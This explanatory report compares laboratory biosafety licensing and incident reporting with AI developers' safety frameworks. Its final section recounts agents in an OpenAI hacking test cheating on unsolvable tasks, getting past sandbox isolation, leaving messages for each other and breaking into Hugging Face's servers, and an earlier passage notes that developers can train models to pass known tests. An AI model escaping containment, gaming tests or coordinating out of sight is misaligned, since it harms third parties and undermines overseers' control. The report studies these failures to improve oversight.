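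These numbers are evidence that the programme intervenes, but they don't measure how many accidents it has prevented. Measuring that would require knowing how often the same laboratories would have had accidents without it. There are no earlier national records to compare with, because there were no national rules on possessing these agents before the programme. Ten suspensions could mean that ten laboratories were dangerous, that inspectors were strict, or that inspectors were lenient and missed another twenty. Deterrence may be the programme's greatest success, but a careless laboratory that improves because its staff fear inspection adds nothing to the number of suspensions.

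The number of denials also doesn't measure how many outbreaks were prevented. If each of the eight denied experiments had a one in ten chance of causing an outbreak (an invented figure), blocking them prevented 0.8 outbreaks on average. If the chance was one in 10,000 (also invented), blocking the same eight prevented 0.0008.

The programme also appears to have missed serious faults. In 2015 the Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly shipped live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. Some experts GAO consulted thought inspectors had paid too little attention to whether laboratory procedures, such as those for killing bacteria before shipment, actually worked. The programme's position was that laboratories must verify their own procedures.

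Inspectors spent time counting vials, which the experts thought did little to prevent theft, because a thief could take a trace from a vial and grow more. Some laboratory staff complained of reviews that checked whether "Rob" in one record was the same person as "Robert" in another. Officials told GAO that it is much easier to see whether a door has a lock than whether people are working safely. The programme grew out of terrorist attacks, so it put security ahead of safety, though nobody had reported a theft since 2003 and the recent high-profile incidents were all accidents.

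After a run of lapses in 2014, two government committees recommended 33 reforms. Haines and Gronvall found that by 2022 the government had ignored six and only partly carried out another 11. One of the 33 was a research programme to test which precautions work, but it didn't exist when Haines and Gronvall wrote. A think tank estimated that $10 million would be enough to start one.

### The cost to defensive research

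Most people who study select agents are working on vaccines, treatments and tests to defend against them, so delaying their work can also reduce safety. Representatives of one laboratory told GAO that they lost a grant because the programme took more than a year to approve a change to their registration. A senior official at another laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one of her scientists was facing a year's wait to register. A former inspector knew a professor of infectious diseases who avoided select agents because of the paperwork.

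Surveys also suggest that the rules burden research. Over 20% of select agent researchers who responded in 2004 and 2005 said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40% had spent research money on required security upgrades. These figures measure irritation and expense, but nobody has counted the vaccines the rules may have delayed or the accidents they may have prevented. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reviewed the literature and found contradictory evidence on whether the programme stifles research.

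Some of the delay comes from understaffing rather than from licensing itself. In August 2017, seven of CDC's 51 inspector posts were vacant. In 2016, CDC took between four and 224 working days to issue its inspection reports, and more than a quarter missed the 30-day target. The longest of these waits was about ten months, and a laboratory may keep repeating a fault until the report identifies it.

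### What a list of known pathogens misses

The programme applies only to agents on its list. According to Morse, officials chose the first 42 by starting from an international export-control list and considering factors such as whether anyone had made an agent into a weapon, how contagious it was and whether treatments existed. They must review the list every two years, and by March 2017 it had 66 entries.

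A list makes it clear to everyone whether the rules apply to them, and an inspector can use it without being an expert virologist. It works for the SARS virus because biologists already know what that virus does. But if a scientist alters an unlisted flu virus so that it spreads more easily, the result may be more dangerous than most listed pathogens and still need no registration. Even the existing entries can be unclear, because microbiologists disagree about where one species ends and another begins. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite 13 cases in which such confusion led to the destruction of microbial collections.

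An alternative is to regulate any organism with dangerous properties, whatever its name. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that regulators couldn't predict those properties from an organism's genes with the certainty regulation requires, and wouldn't be able to for decades. How dangerous a virus is also depends on its host, its surroundings and whether a hospital has a drug for it. The committee also noted that a method good enough to predict from a virus's genes that it would be deadly would help people design a deadly virus.

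Canada relies on judgement instead of a formula. A laboratory needs a government licence for almost any work with human pathogens or toxins, including storing or importing them. If it does research, it must also submit a plan for managing the risks, including those of experiments that could make an organism more harmful. Staff must tell the licence holder and the biological safety officer about any work that might produce a more virulent or communicable pathogen. Canada also keeps a list of agents that require stricter security, but they account for only 0.2% of the work it regulates.

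Under this system the scientist with the altered flu virus needs a licence and a plan, neither of which the select agent rules alone would require. Britain's rules come close to Canada's, since scientists must send regulators a risk assessment before genetically modifying a pathogen. But this requirement appears not to cover someone who makes a virus more dangerous by passing it repeatedly from animal to animal.

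Canada's system clearly has better coverage, but Anderson-Samways and Acharya give no figures on whether Canadian laboratories have fewer accidents as a result. The one interviewee who favoured the Canadian approach had only a weak impression of it and had never worked in Canada. A system that relies on judgement also needs people capable of it. The same interviewee thought CDC officials feared a risk-based system partly because they might be blamed for a bad assessment, whereas with a checklist they could say that the laboratory should have followed it.

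### American policy since May 2025

The United States has since moved towards case-by-case judgement, but only for research connected to federal money. A 2024 policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. In an executive order that month, President Trump told agencies to suspend funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a replacement for the 2024 policy.

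The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026 and describes itself as a shift from lists to a risk-based approach. It names seven outcomes, including making any biological agent more transmissible, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies must not fund research with a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes if the result could seriously harm society. Research that merely could produce one must go to a new independent review body, which should answer within 90 days.

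Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposal falls into either category. If an experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates these rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that report no such risk, to catch false ones.

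The policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged, so American laboratories now face two systems. The select agent rules apply to anyone who handles a listed agent, while the new policy covers every pathogen but only at institutions that take federal money. A privately funded company that engineers an unlisted virus falls outside both. The government has "strongly encouraged" such companies to adopt equivalent procedures, and it plans to explore further legislation. The new policy also doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

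Case-by-case judgement has already drawn criticism. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the wording is vague enough that officials could apply it too loosely or too tightly, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The Chinese article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology said publicly that shutting down the research in question would impede the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

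Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review groups. Separately, in August NIH proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetically altered material to all biohazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents the change as a way to modernise oversight while cutting red tape for low-risk work.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

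Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic said it had loosely modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might repeat dangerous information but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously at a low level. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 and above later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published frameworks that also tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities.

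The table compares Anthropic's levels with the ones they were named after.

| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels |
|---|---|---|
| How does the hazard get a level? | Staff consider how infectious, severe and transmissible the organism is, where it came from and what they will do with it | Anthropic tests the trained model for dangerous abilities |
| What does a high level require? | At BSL-3, enclosed cabinets, controlled airflow and filtered exhaust | At ASL-3, protection against theft of the weights, and filters that block help with weapons |
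| Who decides? | The laboratory, using published advice on known organisms, often with a committee | Anthropic |
| Who can enforce it? | Federal inspectors for select agents; NIH through its grants | Mainly Anthropic; California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework |

Biologists usually know roughly what an organism can do before they bring it into the lab. The American biosafety manual summarises the hazards of many known agents, and when data are missing, it advises precautions that may turn out to be stricter than necessary. An AI developer has no such reference for a model it has just trained. It has to find out what the model can do by testing it, and tests can miss dangerous abilities.

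This difficulty arose in practice in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In one of the company's tests, people using the model wrote markedly better plans for acquiring biological weapons than people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not determine whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The biosafety manual would recommend the same approach for a poorly understood organism, and Anthropic's decision is the best evidence that the borrowed idea changed what a company did.

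The safeguards have more in common with biosecurity than with biosafety. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes the model weights harder to steal, and ran filters to stop customers from getting help with biological weapons. Neither measure has much to do with a model escaping from a test by its own actions. Customer access also has no equivalent in biosafety, since BSL-4 laboratories don't offer the public access to dangerous pathogens, even with safeguards.

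Unlike laboratories, which can't rewrite the select agent regulations, Anthropic can revise its own policy. In October 2024 it separated the model abilities that trigger stronger safeguards from the safeguards, and used "ASL" for the safeguards. This brought the scheme closer to biology, where a pathogen belongs to a risk group and the biosafety level describes the precautions. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that safeguards no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 pathogens keep checking their staff mainly because of the risk from insiders.

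### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. This self-imposed pause, similar to a laboratory suspending its own licence, has no real counterpart in the biosafety manual.

Anthropic removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. It argued mainly that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also wrote that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had hoped, because tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed one. Governments had been slow to act, and some of the security that the higher levels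 required was beyond what one company could achieve alone.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It organises those plans around particular dangers, with a lower threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel types. Anthropic also committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review. It may still choose to pause, but it no longer promises to do so regardless of what its competitors are doing.

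The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023 and could have made it then. A promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were becoming more dangerous. The change shows that AI companies copied the containment levels without the licensing. A university that loses its select agent registration can't continue its work by arguing that a less careful university would otherwise get ahead, because the other university needs a registration too.

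### The case for licensing AI development

Most licences apply when a company sells something. *Catching bugs*, a 2023 study by Anderson-Samways and Acharya, proposes also requiring a licence for research on the highest-risk AI models, as the select agent programme does for research on pathogens. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring one.

The comparison with laboratory licensing is strongest on the problem that defeated Anthropic's promise, which is that a developer that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. The study suggests that if officials can't tell whether a new model is safe, development should slow or pause until they can. A licence could impose that pause on every American developer at once, so none would fall behind its domestic competitors, but it would not bind developers abroad.

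Deciding what should trigger the licence is harder. A laboratory needs one when it acquires a listed pathogen, which is a simple matter of fact, but an AI developer would need one before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Anderson-Samways and Acharya compare this to the problem that the National Research Council found with genes, and suggest looking for warning signs instead, such as a model of unprecedented size or one trained on unusual data. These are easy to check. But a developer with better methods might build an equally dangerous model that is below the size limit, just as an engineered virus may not be on the list of pathogens.

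A developer that knows how its finished model will be tested can train the model to pass, a problem that laboratory inspectors don't have even when a laboratory knows the checklist and tidies up before a visit. The study therefore recommends keeping tests secret from developers, changing them often and never relying on them alone. Secrecy also matters because a published test for a dangerous ability could guide someone who wanted to build a model with that ability.

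An AI licensing agency would also need qualified inspectors, and would have to compete for them with the salaries paid by the companies it inspected. Many select agent inspectors have doctorates, according to GAO, but one former official complained that some arrive straight from university and get five days of training. The agency would also have to work much faster than the select agent programme, where an amendment can take a year, because an AI model could be replaced in that time.

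The laboratory record best supports licensing based on things an inspector can see. An agency could check whether a developer has secured its model weights, vetted the people who can reach them and isolated the computers on which it tests dangerous models, much as laboratory regulators check doors, fingerprints and airflow. It could start these inspections without first settling how dangerous the next model will be.

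## Does incident reporting make laboratories safer?

Inspectors visit a laboratory for a few days every few years, so most of what anyone can learn about its mistakes has to come from its staff.

In July and December 2000, two microbiologists in the United States died after catching *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, at work. Investigators then found 14 earlier laboratory infections with the same bacterium that nobody had reported, eight of them fatal. GAO's *Biological Laboratories* (2010), a study of how hazardous industries collect safety reports, suggests that the two microbiologists might have lived if laboratories had shared what they knew.

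For a report to prevent the next accident, someone first has to notice that something went wrong and tell somebody. The laboratory then has to find the cause and change how people work, and other laboratories have to hear about it and change too. Colleagues must have known about the deaths from meningitis, although they may not have realised that the infections came from the laboratory. But the warning never reached other people who handled the same bacterium.

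Improving only one step in this process may help less than people expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five steps (noticing, reporting, finding the cause, changing practice and spreading the lesson) works 80% of the time, independently of the others. About 33% of incidents would then lead to a change in other laboratories. If staff reported every incident they noticed, the figure would rise to about 41%.

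### How many incidents go unreported?

*Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* (Burmen and Osoga, 2015) provides one of the few direct measurements. It surveyed 116 laboratory workers from 108 health facilities who were attending biosafety training in 2014 and 2015, and 89 of them (77%) had experienced at least one hazardous incident. The 127 incidents they described included 46 spills, 38 injuries from needles and other sharp objects, and 19 cases of inhaling hazardous gas. Only 56 of the 89 workers (63%) had reported their incidents.

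Only 25 of the 116 worked somewhere with a system for reporting exposures, so at least 31 people must have reported exposures without one, presumably by telling a supervisor. A supervisor who hears about a spill can get it cleaned up, but without a system the information probably goes no further.

These figures are rough. The workers recalled events from careers ranging from about ten weeks to 33 years, so 77% is not an annual rate. People who attend a training course may also differ from those who don't, and some may have overstated how much they reported.

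Workers were also more likely to report sharps injuries than other incidents, with odds about three times as high (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.0). This difference can mislead a manager who relies on the log. If staff had reported half of the 46 spills, the log would show 23. With odds three times as high, they would have reported about three-quarters of the 38 sharps injuries, or 29. The manager would wrongly conclude that sharps injuries were more common than spills.

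Richer countries have similar gaps. GAO cites a review of the scientific literature from 1979 to 1999 that found 1,267 laboratory infections with symptoms and 22 deaths, including five fetuses lost after the mother was infected. The reviewers acknowledged that the true numbers were substantially higher. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023), by the London think tank Chatham House, describes a later and broader review that Chatham House carried out with WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and others. That review gathered all public information on laboratory accidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021. It found that few countries require laboratories to report accidents and that published accounts seriously understate the problem.

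Reviews of published accidents help explain how accidents happen. This review attributes most of them to avoidable human error and inadequate procedures. But such reviews can't show how often accidents happen, because nobody knows how many went unpublished or how much laboratory work was done without an accident. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) reports that the United States apparently didn't even know how many high-containment laboratories it had at the time.

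Many incidents that staff report are never shared outside the laboratory. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* describes laboratories that record accidents in a ledger or computer system but never pass the information to a national body or publish it. Some have safety plans that require reporting but no money to carry it out. Reports often need more analysis of root causes. The senior managers who receive them may have contributed to the incident by ignoring workers' concerns, denying them the means to do the job properly, or making them afraid to speak up.

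### An anonymous system in Berlin

A neuroscience department at the Charité hospital in Berlin, with about 100 students, researchers and technicians, began building a quality management system in 2012. It put printed error forms in its laboratories, but hardly anyone filled them in. Staff said they feared punishment and that the forms did not guarantee anonymity.

The department replaced the forms with a website. Dirnagl, Przesdzing and colleagues describe it in *A Laboratory Critical Incident and Error Reporting System for Experimental Biomedicine* (2016) and offer it free to other laboratories. Anyone on the department's network can report an incident in German or English without giving a name. A reviewer receives an email, rates the risk and decides whether anyone needs to act at once. A group of scientists, students and technicians then discusses each report at a monthly meeting and agrees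 on a remedy. The whole department hears about the important cases at its weekly meeting and gets a monthly email covering all of them.

Dirnagl and colleagues illustrate the system with a researcher who ruins an experiment by confusing two faintly labelled chemicals. The group decides to colour the labels and tells everyone why. Real reports included cuts from sharp objects, mislabelled solutions, lost data and mix-ups in assigning animals to treatments, so the system served research quality as much as safety.

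Staff submitted one or two reports a month between early 2014 and mid-2016. At first, about half refused to let anyone outside the quality team read their report, but later, for more than a year, every reporter agreed to share it. Dirnagl and colleagues take this as a sign of trust, and add that every report led to some action. Each report took about 40 minutes to handle, which adds up to between eight and 16 hours a year. The total staff time is higher if several people attend each discussion.

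The department learned things that it had not learned from the paper forms. But its 100 people filed only one or two reports a month, or about one per person every four to eight years. Dirnagl and colleagues say that errors are frequent in laboratories like theirs, so most errors probably still went unreported. The researchers are convinced that the system made their laboratory safer, but they designed it themselves and admit that its effect is hard to measure.

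### What the national figures show

Laboratories with select agents must send the American government a form whenever an agent escapes its primary containment (such as a ventilated cabinet), someone may have been exposed, or an agent goes missing. They must do so even if the exposure was minimal or they later find the missing agent. Reuters reported that the select agent programme's first annual report, published in 2016, covered 199 mishaps (Steenhuysen 2016). Haines and Gronvall cite 193 reported releases for 2018.

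The two numbers may cover different categories, and laboratories' willingness to report may have changed, so the numbers don't show that safety barely changed. GAO had found lapses in reporting to this programme before 2010. The total also combines very different events. For example, a laboratory files a release report when someone drops a vial in a BSL-3 room, even if everyone there is wearing the right protective gear and nobody is exposed.

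The bacterium that causes tuberculosis isn't a select agent, so a privately funded laboratory that spills an unmodified strain doesn't have to report it under either the select agent scheme or NIH's. Other rules, such as those on workplace injuries, may apply. GovAI's proposed registry for AI-assisted biology would have the same gaps unless its designers filled them.

Canada imposes a broader legal duty, requiring the laboratories it licenses to notify the national public health agency of accidental releases and suspected laboratory infections. Because Canada licenses nearly all work with human pathogens, its officials can compare the number of reported incidents with the number of licensed laboratories, which American officials can't do nationwide. A rising rate could still reflect more honest reporting. Some American specialists want better reporting without a law like Canada's. One respondent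 to a survey by ABSA International (2026), the biosafety profession's main association, suggested standard procedures instead, but also wanted someone to check whether institutions were under-reporting.

### What changed after the 2014 anthrax exposure

In June 2014 staff at a CDC laboratory tried to kill samples of anthrax bacteria with a procedure that nobody had validated for anthrax. They moved the samples from a BSL-3 laboratory to a BSL-2 laboratory, where people worked with fewer precautions. The procedure had not worked properly. Haines and Gronvall report that 75 CDC staff were exposed, though none developed symptoms.

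The discovery meant CDC could monitor the exposed staff and give them antibiotics. On 11 July it announced that it had stopped shipping high-hazard biological material while an advisory committee reviewed its procedures, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. The White House told federal laboratories to pause work, review their procedures and search their storage for misplaced pathogens. The government later required laboratories to validate their methods for killing select agents, and it began publishing annual figures on incidents.

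Publicity about the CDC accident did not ensure that other laboratories would quickly find the same mistake in their own work. The accident had shown that a laboratory could fail to kill bacteria and then send live samples to people who believed they were harmless, but the Department of Defense did not discover until 2015 that it had also been shipping live anthrax by mistake.

Two other failures came to light that summer. In January a CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a deadly one, and in March it sent the sample to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. Nobody there was exposed, because the staff happened to handle it at BSL-3 instead of BSL-2, the usual level for the mild strain. In July, workers clearing out a cold room on NIH's campus found six vials of smallpox in a cardboard box dating from 1954. Two still contained live virus. People can't report vials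 they don't know about, so the White House also ordered a search.

An exposure of 75 people at a famous agency attracts attention even without a special reporting system, but near misses don't. The expert committees that reviewed the 2014 accidents recommended a non-punitive system, modeled on aviation's, for reporting near misses as well as accidents. Haines and Gronvall found that nobody had created one as of 2022.

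### How the aviation system works

In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided the same accident a few weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Investigators found that crews had known the maps were inadequate and had misunderstood air traffic controllers' terms, but that the industry's culture made such problems hard to report.

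The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up its own reporting programme. The programme received few reports in its first few months. The FAA also penalises pilots who break its rules, so reporting a mistake meant confessing to the agency that could punish them. The FAA then handed the programme to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and was receiving about 50,000 reports a year by 2010.

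A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees a hazard sends NASA a description in their own words, without going through a manager. Almost anything that threatens safe flight qualifies, including a mistake that had no consequences. NASA's staff sort the reports by urgency because they don't have the resources to analyse all of them in depth. They label the reports with codes from a list of about 1,200 so that they can later search for patterns, such as repeated confusion over the same chart. They also publish lessons in a monthly bulletin called *Callback*.

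The reports are confidential but not anonymous. Staff at NASA know who sent each one and can ask questions. The reviewers in Berlin could do this only if the person chose to give a name. After this follow-up, NASA removes the identifying details. GAO explains that if these details are destroyed in the original report as well as left out of summaries, a court can't order anyone to hand them over.

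The FAA also limits the penalties that people face for incidents they report. This protection doesn't cover crimes or negligence, and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates serious accidents. A pilot who reports misreading an altitude may therefore avoid a penalty, but reporting a crash doesn't remove the pilot's responsibility for it. Safety specialists call this approach a just culture, in which an organisation doesn't punish honest mistakes that people report but still punishes recklessness.

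The research GAO reviewed suggests that pilots would not file reports without this protection. But it also gives anyone who wants immunity a reason to report, whether or not the information is useful. An outside evaluation in 1994 found that some FAA staff suspected this motive and thought the system had limited value. It also found that pilots knew too little about the system and its immunity, so NASA had to publicise the system again nearly 20 years after it began.

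### Do more reports mean fewer accidents?

Airline accident rates have fallen to about a third of their level in the early 1970s. Ritterson and Casagrande, who want laboratories to have an incident reporting system like aviation's, describe the link between reporting and this decline only as a correlation. Aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control also improved in those decades, and there was no comparable industry without a reporting system, so it is hard to tell how much each change mattered.

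Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs filed 300 incident reports in 2000 and, after introducing a new system and training staff to use it, 75,000 in 2005. The number rose because staff were reporting far more of what happened. Some of the reports were clearly useful, such as an early one about a painkiller in nearly the same packaging as a potentially dangerous drug. But neither the increase nor an individual example shows whether fewer patients came to harm.

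The nuclear industry has an even larger system. Workers at American power plants raised an estimated 400,000 concerns a year, according to GAO, and the plants passed about 1% of them to a central industry body, which warned other plants about the important ones. The share of serious reports fell over time. The plants may have become safer, but the share would also fall if the number of serious events stayed constant and workers reported more trivial ones. In 2002, more than 20 years after this system began, a plant in Ohio turned out to have a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of its reactor vessel, where corrosion had eaten through an important barrier against a release of radiation.

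For laboratories, the evidence that reporting reduces accidents is weaker still. Dirnagl and colleagues write that reporting systems have rarely, if ever, been proven effective in a controlled setting, and they think nobody could run a controlled test by comparing one laboratory that has a system with another that doesn't. Two laboratories would be too few, but a funder could introduce a system in a hundred laboratories at randomly chosen times and compare those that had it with those still waiting. The experiment would need a measure of safety that did not depend on people's willingness to report, such as blood tests for infection or automatic records of airflow failures. Serious infections might be too rare to detect a difference, but the experiment could show whether equipment and procedures failed less often.

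The case that reporting improves knowledge is much stronger than the case that it makes laboratories safer, and a lack of reports has made risks harder to estimate. After the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014, NIH hired Ritterson and Casagrande's firm to estimate the risk of an accident. The firm could compare the risks of different experiments but didn't have enough data to say how large any of them was. It estimated that a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. It had to take its rates of human error mainly from aerospace and nuclear power. The only source it found from biological workplaces was a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota.

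Reporting can also help when no one learns a general lesson from it, because someone who reports an exposure at once can get treatment and stay away from other people. Ritterson and Casagrande consider this crucial, since mistakes made after an exposure can turn one infection into an outbreak. People who want AI developers to report incidents can therefore cite evidence from laboratories that reports speed up the response and reveal unknown problems, but laboratories don't yet provide evidence that reporting reduces the number of accidents.

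### Why American laboratories still lack a national system

Members of Congress introduced bills in 2009 to create a reporting system for all biological laboratories. The next year GAO recommended that any such system be voluntary, open to every worker and strongly confidential. It also recommended that the system cover hazards and minor incidents as well as accidents. GAO recommended three improvements to the existing select agent reports, too. The Department of Agriculture agreed to all three, but the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CDC and NIH, rejected two and accepted only part of the third.

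The recommendation for a non-punitive system resurfaced after the accidents of 2014. In 2016 the government's advisory board on biosecurity proposed a database of incidents and near misses, partly at the urging of Ritterson and Casagrande's firm. The White House's guidance on risky pathogen research, issued in January 2017, did not adopt the proposal.

Fear of publicity is one obstacle to incident reporting. Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions were reluctant to share information after *USA Today* ran a series of articles on laboratory accidents. Institutions also lacked a standard definition of a reportable incident, and one that reported everything could look more dangerous than one that concealed its accidents. Governments also worry about becoming known for letting pathogens escape.

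Money seems a less convincing explanation. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and incident tracking, about 0.1% of one NIH institute's budget. The lack of an agency responsible for every laboratory mattered more. As of May 2025, no overarching federal law governed laboratory biosafety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

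Timing may matter too. Aviation got its reporting system after 92 people died, and the nuclear industry built its own after the accident at Three Mile Island. The American laboratory accidents of 2014 were embarrassing, but nobody died, and the public lost interest.

### NIH's proposal of August 2026

In 2026 NIH proposed a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center as part of a draft policy to extend its biosafety rules to all biohazards. Institutions could send the centre confidential reports of near misses and procedural problems, and it would look for patterns across laboratories. The table compares the proposed centre with the aviation system.

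| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | NIH's proposed centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report? | Individual aviation workers | Institutions |
| Who receives the reports? | NASA, which does not regulate aviation | A federally funded research centre |
| What happens to identities? | NASA removes them after any follow-up | The centre must remove them |
| What protection do reporters get? | Limited immunity from FAA penalties | NIH will not use the report for enforcement or funding decisions |
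| What does the protection exclude? | Accidents, crimes and negligence | Laboratory infections and releases into the environment |

The proposal includes most of the features that specialists had asked for, but the draft invites reports from institutions, not individual workers. A technician would have to persuade the university to send in a report that might embarrass it. In aviation, a mechanic can write to NASA without asking the airline. The draft also binds only NIH, so the select agent programme could still act on a violation, and a professor could still punish a student for mentioning one.

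The draft would also change what institutions must report to NIH. They would have to notify NIH of the most serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. At BSL-3 and BSL-4, these incidents would include equipment failures even when a backup worked. Extra layers of protection tend to hide such warnings. At BSL-2, according to a comparison of the current and proposed rules from NIH (2026), laboratories would no longer have to report every overt exposure, but mainly those that required treatment specific to the agent, beyond first aid.

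ABSA International had asked NIH to base reporting on risk, because reports about harmless organisms take time and may yield no lessons. But GAO's earlier study found that broad definitions helped workers learn what to report, which is a reason for an industry new to reporting to use them. The draft could meet both concerns if institutions reported minor events to the voluntary centre, but they are not required to.

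The draft does more for the later steps in this process. NIH's current report form is optional, but the new one, published for comment alongside the policy (NIH, 2026), would be compulsory. Institutions would have to state the root cause, the corrective actions and a timetable for any actions not yet taken. NIH would publish an annual summary so that others could see trends. Institutions would also have to post every incident report on a public website, including reports of lower-risk incidents that they need not send to NIH.

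Public posting would help laboratories learn from each other, but could also discourage reporting. The form leaves out the names of the staff involved but includes the lead scientist's. A graduate student who reported a needlestick injury could therefore put a supervisor's name on a public list of accidents, and that supervisor may decide whether the student gets a degree. NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026), a record of comments from campus safety staff, includes the suggestion that anonymity would encourage people to report. The Berlin department had the same experience with its paper forms.

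The public comment period ended on 19 October 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so it can't bind any laboratory before late April 2027. Even then, it wouldn't bind private laboratories that take no NIH money.

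## What did the AI containment failures of 2026 show about noticing and disclosing incidents?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a containment failure, the AI equivalent of a pathogen escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May, and the company has published enough dates to trace what happened after each one.

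The models were attempting ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. OpenAI ran thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task over many steps without human direction. It intended each agent to stay in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with the others. It also turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so got past the isolation controls and reached the internet.

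### Four warnings before the attack

The table draws on that account and on a longer technical report that OpenAI published on the same day, 26 August.

| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tried to reach the internet and failed | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet and left messages for each other in an internal software store | An internal team saw some of this | Testing continued, and the leaders who responded in July did not know what it meant |
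| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff, who traced it to agents taking the test | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded the software store until it crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | The security team | They rebuilt the store, and testing restarted |

Only the failed attempt on 8 May was strictly a near miss, because the later events did some harm. On 26 May, agents in another project used strangers' accounts to put material on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack on Hugging Face, but its models had already reached the company more than six weeks before that attack.

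The late May warning failed at reporting, the second of the five steps between noticing an incident and spreading its lesson. A team noticed that agents were on the internet, but the significance of their messages never reached the people who later needed to know. In August OpenAI was still reviewing why. One possible reason is that its staff see models cheat so often that they don't bother to report another example. OpenAI calls cheating a common problem in training.

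On 27 June the warning did reach the staff responsible for responding. They knew that agents in the test were exchanging messages and moving through the network, but they let the test continue. Staff in a BSL-3 laboratory stop work when the airflow alarm sounds and investigate afterwards, whereas work at OpenAI continued unless somebody decided that the alarm was serious enough to stop it.

The response in early July was more thorough, but it dealt with only part of the cause. The security team removed the weaknesses that the agents had used, but the agents still had tasks they could not solve and therefore a reason to look for other weaknesses. On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, they were back on the internet. Jens Rasmussen had warned that if investigators remove one cause of an accident, another will probably trigger it.

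OpenAI did quickly report the flaw the agents had found, telling the maker of the software store about it on 6 July. Software companies have an established custom of reporting flaws to one another, but they had none for reporting a model that looks for them.

### Nine days to identify the source

Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that the intruder took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The rest let the agents run their own code on 41 production servers and download four private collections of source code.

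On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face made the announcement before it knew the full extent of the damage. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the company added a detailed timeline on 27 July and corrected some of its statements about other companies on 30 July. The day after the first announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

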